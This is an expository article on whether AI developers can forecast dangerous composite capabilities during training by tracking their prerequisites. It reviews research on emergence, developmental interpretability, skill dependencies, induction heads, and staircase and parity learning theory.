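# Forecasting Dangerous Composite Capabilities from Their Learned Prerequisites

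## Composite capabilities and the argument for early warning

A composite capability is an ability that requires several simpler abilities, its prerequisites, used together or in sequence. For example, someone breaking into a company's computers has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move from one machine to the next and avoid detection. Skill at three of these does not make up for being unable to do the fourth. Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems learn the prerequisites of a dangerous composite capability before they acquire the capability itself. If they do, a developer who tracks the prerequisites during training could anticipate the dangerous capability in time to pause the run, change the data or prepare safeguards.

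The hope for early warning is reasonable but still mostly untested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all the evidence for it is retrospective. Researchers take a finished model, work out which internal structure mattered, then check earlier saved copies to see when it formed. To give a real warning, they would have to spot the structure during training and predict the capability before it appears.

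### Training, loss and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Programmers choose the general form of the function and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers never enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", which the network learns from data instead.

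A language model is trained on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If a model gives "trees" a probability of 1% after "apples grow on", its loss at that token is 4.6. If it gives a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.7. Gradient descent lowers the loss over many steps. At each step the computer works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the predictions on a batch of text, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to match. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one of these steps. The public Pythia models come with checkpoints from throughout training, so anyone can compare what a model could do after one billion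 tokens of text with what it could do after two billion.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position and takes information from each in proportion to its weight. For example, in "the cat slept because it was tired", one head might move information about "cat" to "it".

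A circuit is a part of the network, such as a few attention heads, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers find circuits largely by changing the model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the usual method, activation patching. Researchers run the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, record one component's output, and use it to replace the same component's output in a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model then puts the Colosseum in Paris, the component has a causal role in recalling the location.

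### A question with two steps

The running example is a harmless composite task, completing the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To do this, a model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the ability to use the first to retrieve the second.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether it really goes through Texas. They found a group of internal features that stood for Texas, suppressed it, and switched on the features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". So the middle step exists and the answer depends on it, although the same analysis found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. (The method gives its inventors a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts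 they try, so this is a good case and perhaps not a typical one.)

A finished commercial model doesn't reveal how the ability formed, so Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, each linking one entity to another, and on questions that chain two such facts. The models first memorised both the single facts and the chained questions. Well after that, they began to answer new chained questions, but only when both facts had already appeared in other chains. Later still, they could answer questions where the first fact in the chain was one they had seen only on its own, but they never learned to do this when the second fact was.

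### Why a smooth loss can hide a new ability

Nothing in the overall loss curve need mark the moment when chaining begins to work. Write the loss after *t* steps as a weighted sum,

L(t) = p₁ℓ₁(t) + p₂ℓ₂(t) + …,

where pₖ is the share of tokens whose prediction depends mainly on skill *k*, and ℓₖ is the average loss on those tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on chaining two facts, and that the loss on such tokens drops from 5 to 1 almost at once. The total moves by 0.00004. Thousands of other skills are meanwhile arriving at their own times, the common ones early and the rare ones late, and the sum of many small cliffs is a smooth slope. Barez and colleagues give this account, under the name of the quantisation model of neural scaling, as one explanation of how abrupt changes fit under a smooth curve.

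Even a broad skill can develop with little visible effect on a model's average loss. One way to measure how much a model benefits from a long context is to subtract its loss at the 50th token of a passage from its loss at the 500th. In experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, this difference changed abruptly during training, while the ordinary loss curve showed only a small bump. They warn that most transitions are too small to produce even a small bump in the loss curve.

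The word for such arrivals, emergence, has two uses. The older one compares models of different sizes. In 2022 a group mainly at Google defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET notes that this definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though the paper's argument relies on both. Three-digit addition became the standard example because models failed at it up to a certain scale and then improved sharply, though some researchers attribute this pattern to how answers were scored.

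The other use concerns a single training run. Let A(t) be the test ability after *t* steps of training, in the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. Then the emergence time is the first step at which that ability reaches a fixed threshold θ:

T = min { t : A(t) ≥ θ }.

The threshold θ has to be absolute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) first used half of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in one run broke that definition. The formula doesn't require a jump, so an ability that rises slowly past θ also has an emergence time. Developers can forecast a slow rise by extrapolating from the ability itself, but they need another signal when A(t) stays flat until shortly before it rises sharply.

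Grokking is the clearest case of that. A small network learning arithmetic with remainders gets its training examples right early on, but stays near chance on new examples for a long time before improving sharply. During that long period, the circuit that does the arithmetic properly is gradually growing. Much of the optimism about early warning comes from this observation, although Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that its numbers carry over to the training of large language models.

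### The argument in five premises

To get from there to a warning about a dangerous capability, five things have to be true.

1. Decomposition: the dangerous capability consists of simpler abilities that it cannot do without. If this is false, a model can reach the same result by another route, as when it memorises that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The danger then arrives while the supposed prerequisites are still missing, and an alarm that waits for them never sounds.

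2. Order: training produces the prerequisites before the whole, and does so in the run at hand, not merely in most runs. Otherwise there is nothing to see in advance. The experiment by Ye and colleagues already contains a complication. When they left the single facts out of the training data altogether, the model still learned to chain, only later. A monitor that asked for single facts, a kind of question this model had never met, could easily have missed what was forming.

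3. Measurability: someone can recognise the prerequisites, either by testing the model's behaviour or by examining the network. If nobody can, the order may be perfectly real and of no use. Behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but seldom that it is absent, and a better way of prompting sometimes reveals abilities that earlier tests missed. Internal measurements have the opposite weakness. During the memorisation phase, Ye and colleagues could already read the middle entity (the "Texas") out of the network 92% of the time, yet the model could not answer new chained questions. The information was there and the ability was not.

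4. Usable warning: the gap between the prerequisites and the whole is long enough and regular enough to act on, with few enough false alarms. Howe defines the two quantities that matter. Lead time is the emergence time minus the time of the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off the alarm even though the capability never arrives in them. Without this premise a warning can be true and worthless. Any model that can plan a cyberattack can also spell, so an alarm triggered by correct spelling would come early every time, and would also go off for every model that never becomes dangerous.

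5. Transfer: all of this holds for dangerous capabilities in the largest models. If it does not, the research remains good science about small networks. Howe did forecast, run by run, when an ability would emerge in small transformers, but limits the claim to named capabilities whose mechanism researchers already know. Dangerous capabilities are harder even to define as a score. CSET gives the example of a RAND experiment on whether language models help people to plan biological attacks, in which groups spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans. It is far from obvious what A(t) would be there, let alone how to compute it at every checkpoint.

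### Who hopes for such warnings

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) applies the idea to thresholds in AI governance. It describes "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a given high-impact action, and arranges them on a scale from basic abilities up to the red lines that developers should not cross. Developers would report each skill to government AI safety institutes when they first identify it, and could tie their own safety commitments to it. These skills satisfy premise 1 by definition, but the definition gives much less support to premise 4, because a skill can be necessary and still emerge in the same week as the action it enables.

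Developmental interpretability is the research programme most directly concerned with this question. It studies how structures form in a network during training, whereas ordinary mechanistic interpretability studies how the finished network works. Kendiukhov likens the two to embryology and anatomy. In *Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland (2023) describes the aim as developing tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

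The founding statement, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023), came the same month, in July 2023. It focuses on phase transitions, which are short stretches of training in which a network's structure changes qualitatively. It argues that these transitions demonstrably occur, are easy to spot, and probably follow common patterns across networks. In the best case, developers could intervene while a dangerous capability was forming, or abort the run. John Wentworth replied that this undersold the case. He argued that change between transitions is slow and easy to extrapolate from, but that extrapolation fails at the transitions, so those are what safety work has to catch.

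The programme turned to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, for a detector. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how much freedom the parameters have near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A small λ means that many settings do about equally well, which in this theory counts as a simpler solution. When λ changes, the network may be reorganising, even if the loss hardly changes. The programme's founders acknowledged that the theory concerns an idealised statistical learner and that its link to gradient descent was a conjecture. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who reviewed the agenda favourably, listed this link among the missing pieces.

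Hoogland and colleagues also set out how the agenda might fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, or transitions might be so constant that nobody could sort them. Transitions might also involve the whole network at once, or produce structures too isolated from each other to explain the model as a whole. In an exchange under the post, a reader asked whether one could see, before a transition, what the network was about to learn. Daniel Murfet, one of the four founders, answered that test performance lags behind a transition, and that the learning coefficient seemed to move earlier in the small cases they had examined. He did not know whether it moved early enough to catch a structure "when it starts". Noticing a change already under way is useful, but it falls short of what premise 4 requires.

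The evidence since then has not settled his doubt. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), the programme's main empirical paper, used turning points in the learning-coefficient curve to divide transformer training into stages in two settings, and found that these stages coincided with significant changes in structure and behaviour. It presents the two settings as case studies and warns that other networks may develop differently. Barez and colleagues call the result central to the programme, but add that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. The programme's emphasis has also shifted, and by early 2025 Timaeus, the organisation behind it, described its agenda as understanding how training data give rise to a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus researchers were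 joining researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new nonprofit, since renamed Resolution. The founders expect to use learning theory to decide when in training to intervene, and to draw on other fields to decide what to aim for.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that a general-purpose detector can always give warning. *Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post explaining a preprint, uses a distinction from physics between two kinds of transition. In the first, the valley in which the system sits flattens beforehand. The time a system takes to settle after a disturbance is inversely proportional to the curvature of the valley floor, so the system settles more slowly and its fluctuations grow, both of which can be measured. In the second, another valley becomes the better one while the first keeps its shape, and the system jumps without these signs. The post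 holds that training contains both kinds, and that for the abrupt kind one can at best catch the first seed of the new state as it forms. A warning based on prerequisites would not depend on the shape of the valley, because the earlier ability can be detected even if the later one arrives suddenly. It would, however, require the earlier ability to be a prerequisite in a strong enough sense to justify the warning.

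## What it means for one capability to be a prerequisite of another

"Prerequisite" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one need not support the others. To illustrate the differences, let A be recalling that Dallas is in Texas and B be answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

- Part by construction: whoever designed task B built it out of task A. This holds for the Dallas question, because its author chained one fact to another. It is a statement about the question and implies nothing about any network.

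- Data saving: a model needs less data to learn B if it also trains on A. This held for the small transformers of Ye and colleagues, which could learn to chain facts without seeing the single facts on their own, but took longer.

- Circuit use: the circuit that does B takes the output of the circuit for A as its input. This holds, at least in part, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal Texas with California.

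- Unavoidability: no possible way of doing B avoids A. This fails for the Dallas question, because a model can simply memorise the answer.

A stricter task comes closer to making a prerequisite unavoidable. Suppose that every prompt invents some towns and regions, states which region each town is in and what each region's capital is, and then asks for the capital of one town's region. No model can have memorised the answer, so any method that works has to use both facts. Even then, the network need not represent the region as a separate step.

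### Each relation can hold without the next

The easiest relation to establish is that one task is part of another by construction. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 38 composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". They stress that these dependencies are "design-level" and make no claim about what happens inside a model. The composites usually, but not always, emerged after their parts.

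Training a model on the parts of a task may also do little to improve its performance on the whole. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on data-structure operations, such as inserting 4 at a given position in the list 1, 2, 3. One copy trained on single operations and the other on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. When the test sequences mixed insertions with deletions, the copy trained on single operations did little or no better than the original model. The copy trained on sequences did well on them and matched the other copy on single operations. He, Li and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from single operations to sequences partly to compounding errors, and partly to the training not covering the states that arise in the middle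 of a sequence. They did not measure how much sequence data each copy would have needed afterwards, so training on single operations might still have made sequences easier to learn.

Data saving has a formal definition, which comes from Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They draw a skills graph, with an arrow from A to B if

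N(A, B) ≤ N(B),

where N(B) is the amount of data a model needs to learn B from examples of B alone, and N(A, B) is the total it needs from an equal mixture of both. "Learning" means getting the loss on unseen examples of B down to a set level. Since half of the mixture consists of examples of A, an arrow means that the model needs at most half as many examples of B as before.

One test used short logic puzzles in which each variable takes its value, or the opposite value, from another variable. Models trained on a mixture of the first three links in the chain reached the target loss on the third link in 35.9% fewer steps than models trained on the third link alone. The earlier links look like prerequisites in the everyday sense, but the same method also found that practice on the tens digit of a sum helped models learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, although the ones digit doesn't depend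 on the tens column.

The graph also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen, Roberts and colleagues found 97.4% of the possible arrows when they sorted one dataset by type of instruction, 42.7% when they sorted another by task category, and only 3.9% when they sorted a collection of legal texts by source. If nearly every skill helps nearly every other, the graph is of no use as a list of skills to monitor.

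The skills graph was meant for choosing training data, and later work found it less reliable for this than it first seemed. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods, including Skill-it, with drawing equally from each group of texts, and found that none of the existing methods was consistently better. The general form of their equations fitted well, but their estimates of how much one group of texts affects another were inaccurate. Skill-it measures these influences in separate runs before training. The paper's own method, also called Aioli, re-estimates them during training, and it beat equal sampling on all six datasets. The groups were broad sources such as books and code, so the result doesn't bear directly on narrow skills, but it is a reason not to assume that dependencies measured once are fixed.

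Data saving can also occur without circuit use. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even. They used four small tasks of four bits each and a composite task covering all sixteen bits. With the small tasks in the data, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples. Without them, none did. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 also learned the composite, more slowly than the deeper networks but faster than networks trained on the composite alone. A deeper network could compute the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in the second, but a network with one hidden layer has no later hidden layer to do the combining. Michaud and colleagues therefore infer that part of the benefit does not come from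 reusing early features in later layers. They also call the task fairly contrived.

A network may also use a circuit that it could have done without. It might find the parity of sixteen bits by combining four smaller parities, but it could also count the ones and check whether the total is even. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from transformers. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Vernon Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "Vernon", it raises the probability of "Dursley". It finds the earlier passage using the output of a previous-token head, which records at each position what came just before. In a small transformer, all eight heads in the second layer came to behave to some extent like induction heads. Switching off the strongest one after training lowered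 accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others compensated. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of the eight active, it still learned the task, though somewhat later, whichever head they chose. The full network therefore used its strongest head even though it could have learned the task without it.

### Why order does not show dependence

If capability A always forms before capability B, B may depend on A, or A may just be easier or more common in the data. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, with frequencies 1 and 0.1. The training signal from the rarer task was ten times weaker, but the network needed only about twice as long to learn it, and made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. Anyone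 looking at the two learning curves could easily mistake the common task for a prerequisite, although neither task helps with learning the other.

The cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of the two tasks, and each task then progresses at its own rate. Adam, the optimiser in this experiment, also rescales the step for each parameter. SignGD is an extreme version that keeps only the sign of the total gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount at every step. Until the network learns the common task, that task's gradient is much larger and determines nearly all the signs. Afterwards, that gradient almost vanishes and the rare task determines the signs, with steps just as large as before. In a simplified model of two tasks, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the ratio of learning times under SignGD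 levels off at two as the second task becomes rarer. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio keeps growing in proportion to the imbalance, and Adam is somewhere in between.

Their Resource model puts this into one equation:

duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀).

Here uᵢ is the unlearned part of task *i*, which falls from 1 to 0. Training time is *t*, the frequency of the task is pᵢ, and η is an effective learning rate. The product pᵢuᵢ represents the size of the task's gradient, which is large when the task is common and still mostly unlearned. Tasks compete for the network's capacity for change, and the fraction is the share that task *i* gets. N₀ represents capacity that no task gets, which grows with, for example, noise in the gradients.

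With frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and N₀ set to zero, the common task starts with 1/1.1, or 91%, of the capacity and the rare one with 9%. Dividing one task's equation by the other's gives u₂ = u₁^0.1, so when the network has learned 90% of the common task, it has learned only 21% of the rare one. Adding the two equations shows that the total amount learned grows at the constant rate η. The common task therefore reaches 90% at time (0.9 + 0.21)/η, or about 1.1/η, and the rare one at about (1 + 0.9)/η, or 1.9/η. The ratio of these times is 1.7, close to the factor of two in the experiment and far from the tenfold difference in frequency.

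The same paper has a case where order does reflect dependence. The network learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four, with equal frequencies. It began to learn the four-bit task just as it finished the two smaller ones. Parity gets harder with more bits, which might alone have explained the order, so Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally large but unrelated to the smaller tasks. The network learned the replacement much later, so the smaller tasks must have helped with the original. The Resource model can represent such dependence with an extra factor in the numerator, designed to hold a task back until the network has learned its prerequisites.

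An easy first check, based on the model, is to make the rare task common. The learning order should reverse if it comes from task frequency and stay the same if it comes from dependence. In one of the simulations, three tasks formed a chain, and the model learned them in chain order even though the first was the rarest.

Logs of AI agents at work raise the same problem. *SE-GoS* (2026) describes a system that maps the relations between 1,000 skills available to an agent. It counts a dependency only if the agent used two skills in order on a successful task and the recorded outputs of one matched the inputs of the other. In its trial, 68 ordered pairs met the first condition, but none met the second, mainly because about two-thirds of the skills had no recorded inputs or outputs.

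Human development is also a doubtful guide to prerequisites. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) arrange 14 domains of cognition in three layers, based on which abilities people develop first and which seem to support others. They treat these as separate criteria and give more weight to support when the two conflict. They acknowledge that their procedure does not validate the proposed dependencies, and point out that language models can do well at difficult reasoning yet count unreliably.

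### Removing the prerequisite

Researchers can test directly whether B depends on A, rather than just forming after it, by preventing the model from learning A and checking whether B still forms. They can remove the training signal for A, as Michaud and colleagues did with the small parities, or keep the circuit for A from forming. If B forms on schedule, A only happened to come first. If B forms late, learning A reduces the data needed to learn B. If B never forms, learning B in that setting requires A, at least within any practical amount of training.

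Testing whether one capability is a prerequisite of another requires intervening during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that disabling part of a finished model can show only whether the model needs that part now, not whether it needed that part to learn. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in linking grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. This specialisation appears abruptly during training, and soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

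To test whether the improvement depended on the heads, they added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. This is good evidence of dependence, but the penalty discourages attention between related words in general, which almost any method of judging grammar might use. The result therefore doesn't show that the improvement depends on the specialised heads in particular.

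Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test on induction heads and got the opposite result. In ordinary training, many induction heads appear within a short time, and the loss drops sharply. An influential hypothesis held that their appearance also starts in-context learning more broadly, meaning the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. To test this hypothesis, Şahin and colleagues trained billion-parameter models but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the data. The models still read these tokens but were not trained to predict them.

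After 5,000 steps, the altered model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normal one. A control model with equally many tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the altered model's poor copying wasn't due to having less training signal. Yet the altered model learned to continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo" and to do similar tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model. Across 34 such tasks, with prompts from which it could not copy the answer, its final accuracy was 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

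Some pattern matching survived in the altered model, where one head at some point scored above 80% on a test of induction-like attention, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. So the experiment rules out the sudden transition as a prerequisite of in-context learning, but a small remnant of the same mechanism could still be one. The main comparison also rests on one random seed, although two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. A developer who relied on a surge of induction heads to predict in-context learning would have had no warning in the altered run.

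### When there is more than one route

A removal test covers only how a model learned a capability in one setting, and a model with a different design can learn it another way. *Copy-Paste Language Models (2026)* describes transformers with a built-in component for copying earlier text. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied better than ordinary models but had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Counting induction heads to track copying ability would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Tools could cause a similar problem, since a model that can call a calculator has less need for an arithmetic circuit.

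A single model can answer questions of the same form in different ways. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a range of two-step tasks and looked for the intermediate answer in its layers. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the English word "authentic" appeared in the layers before "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the analysis detected no trace of the director. This doesn't prove that the model answered without using the director as an intermediate step, but a second method of reading the layers and an intervention on them both supported that conclusion. The analysis included only questions where the model could also do each step separately, so a behavioural test would have found both prerequisites in either case.

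Routes can also compete. In the BERT experiments, suppressing the grammatical heads let the model learn another useful strategy sooner. Suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model for some time afterwards. Blocking or monitoring one route may therefore change which route the model learns.

A model can gain the composite capability by any one route, but it needs every step in that route, so an alarm tied to A covers only the routes that include A. A developer could set an alarm for each known route, but this would still miss unknown routes and would add false alarms. If ten alarms each had an independent 5% chance of going off on a harmless run, about 40% of harmless runs would set off at least one.

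An early warning requires circuit use on every route that training is reasonably likely to take. Knowing that A is part of B by construction gives a developer something to look for, but no reason to expect the network to use it. From data saving, a developer can infer how training tends to go when examples of A are available, but little about a run where B can be learned without them. Unavoidability would guarantee that B never arrives without A, but a warning doesn't require that much, and the abilities that satisfy it tend to be so general that nearly every model has them. Circuit use on the likely routes is a weaker condition than the first of the five premises, which requires unavoidability. It is still demanding, because circuits found in one finished model show only the routes that model took.

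Even if the circuit for B uses the circuit for A, A may give no advance warning of B, because the two may form together if A is of no use to the network until B exists.

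## When gradient descent has to learn the parts first

Gradient descent changes a parameter only if a small change would immediately lower the loss. A part that is useful by itself can therefore form early, while one that helps only once the other parts exist gets little or no training signal. For a few simple tasks, theorists have proved which parts form first and how much longer learning takes without them.

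### Staircase functions

In the simplest of these tasks, the input is a string of *d* bits, each +1 or −1 at random. The label depends on only a few of the bits, and the network has to find out which. Compare two possible labels:

direct: y = x₁x₂x₃x₄

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The direct label is a parity written as a product, which is −1 whenever an odd number of the four bits are −1. Neither label is hard to identify with unlimited computing time. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four bits out of 100, and each example of the direct label rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right four bits.

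Gradient descent can't go through the choices like this. It relies on the correlation between the label and a guess, which is the average of their product over the inputs. If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the guess is x₁x₂x₃, the product simplifies to x₄, which averages zero. A guess with three of the four bits right does no better than one with none right. With the staircase label, multiplying by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄, which averages 1, so gradient descent can detect x₁ immediately.

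Learning x₁ then makes x₂ easier to find. Consider a single neuron that computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ is a smooth curve with slope σ′. At the start of training, gradient descent changes w₂ in proportion to the average of y · σ′(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) · x₂. To a first approximation, the slope contains a term proportional to w₁x₁. Multiplying that term by x₂ gives w₁x₁x₂, which matches the second term of the staircase, so the change in w₂ is proportional to w₁.

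Each weight starts at about 1/√d, or 0.1 when *d* is 100. When w₁ has grown to about 1, the signal for w₂ is ten times stronger than at the start. The signal for w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, so it strengthens as w₂ grows, and likewise for w₄. With the direct label, the signal for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three, which is about 1/1,000 at the start, so no weight can grow first and strengthen the signal for the rest.

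A signal of strength *s* stands out from random noise after about 1/s² examples. That is about a million (1,000²) examples for the direct label and about 100 for the staircase.

### Leap

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) describes which functions have this helpful structure. A function written as a sum of products of variables has the property if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable that the earlier ones lack. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because its last term introduces x₃ and x₄ together.

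Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalise this to a number, the leap. It is the largest number of new variables that a learner has to find at once when it takes the terms in the best order. For instance, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because the terms add one, two and four new variables. A function with leap *k* should take about

d^max(k−1, 1)

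steps to learn, with one new example per step. The table applies this to 100 input bits, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Label | Leap | Steps when d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ | 8 | 100,000,000,000,000 |

A single intermediate term can thus make a very large difference, but only if the network builds its own features as it learns. Methods that only combine a fixed set of features need at least about d⁴ examples for either of the four-bit labels, or 100 million when *d* is 100, so the extra terms don't help them.

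In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on inputs of *d* = 100 bits. The label was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, and the length of each plateau roughly tracked the number of new variables in the next term. The network took about *d* steps to learn x₁, about *d*³ for each of the next two terms, which add four variables each, and about *d*⁴ for the last, which adds five.

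Learning a "part" here can mean learning only which variables matter. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has the merged-staircase property, although it contains no products of two or three bits. Its single-bit terms show which bits are relevant but not how to combine them. This is closer to learning which words of a question are relevant than to learning one step of the answer. The leap measures how hard it is to find the variables, and Abbe and colleagues point out that when there are many of them, computing a large parity may still be hard after the network has found them all.

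### What is proved about staircases

The 2022 theorem shows that, for binary inputs and very wide two-layer networks, the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to *d*. The property is also sufficient, except for a negligible set of coefficients, some of them highly symmetric.

The formula for larger leaps is a conjecture about fully connected networks. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for a restricted family of functions and for two-layer networks whose inputs follow a bell curve instead of being bits. Their proof also assumes that the layers are trained one at a time and that the size of the weights is limited. The experiment with 300 neurons used ordinary training, and its results still followed the formula. Abbe and colleagues' proof that no faster method exists covers learners that work with noisy averages, which are a good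 model of gradient descent but don't strictly include training on one example at a time.

An easier term also has to be related to the harder one to help. In *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024), the relation is in the inputs, not the label. A network has to tell pure noise from noise that contains two hidden patterns. The easy pattern is an unusually wide spread in one direction. The hard pattern lies in another direction and changes only statistics more complicated than the average and the spread. With d input dimensions, a single neuron needs about d log² d examples to find the easy pattern alone and about d³ to find the hard one alone. For d = 128, that is about 3,000 examples and 2 million examples, again ignoring constants.

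If the strengths of the two patterns vary independently from example to example, finding the easy pattern doesn't help the neuron find the hard one, which still takes about d³ examples. If the strengths are correlated, the neuron can find both patterns in about d log² d examples. Bardone and Goldt also trained larger networks, which began to learn the hard pattern after about 10,000 steps when the strengths were correlated and after about a million when they weren't.

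This makes it hard to use the easy pattern as a warning of the hard one. When the patterns were independent, a long plateau separated them, but learning the easy one had no effect on learning the hard one. Learning the easy one did help when the patterns were correlated, which eliminated the long plateau between them.

### Parity and hidden progress

A direct parity has no easier terms to learn first, so a network might have to search blindly until it happens on the right bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training many kinds of network, including small transformers, on parities of two to four bits hidden among up to 30. At the best learning rate, every kind of network learned them within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. In nearly all cases, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

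The networks' learning times didn't fit a blind search, which is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. In a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual. When Barak and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, the networks took about as long to learn the parity as before. So the initial weights largely determined when a network would learn the parity, long before any performance test could have shown it.

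The gradient contains a faint signal about which bits are relevant from the beginning. For a four-bit parity among 100 bits, the signal is proportional to a product of three weights (about 1/1,000) for a relevant bit and a product of five (about 1/100,000) for an irrelevant one. Each step therefore pushes the relevant weights slightly further than the others, and the differences add up. The network's answers hardly improve in the meantime, because they depend on all four relevant weights being large at once. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network and three or more relevant bits, the share of training spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the input gets longer.

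Progress was visible in the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose during the plateau, and it distinguished networks that were approaching the solution from networks trained on random labels. A developer could use it without knowing which bits matter, but would need something to compare the rise with and wouldn't learn from it what the network was about to learn.

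Other internal measures might miss the progress. Researchers often look for hidden knowledge by freezing a network and training a simple readout on its internal activity. Abbe and colleagues proved that when the label is a single product of several variables and the network is narrow, no readout of the hidden layer can fit the label until training is within a logarithmic factor of its full length. Before then, the weights have moved only slightly from their starting values. A measure of change can detect this movement because, unlike a readout, it subtracts the starting values.

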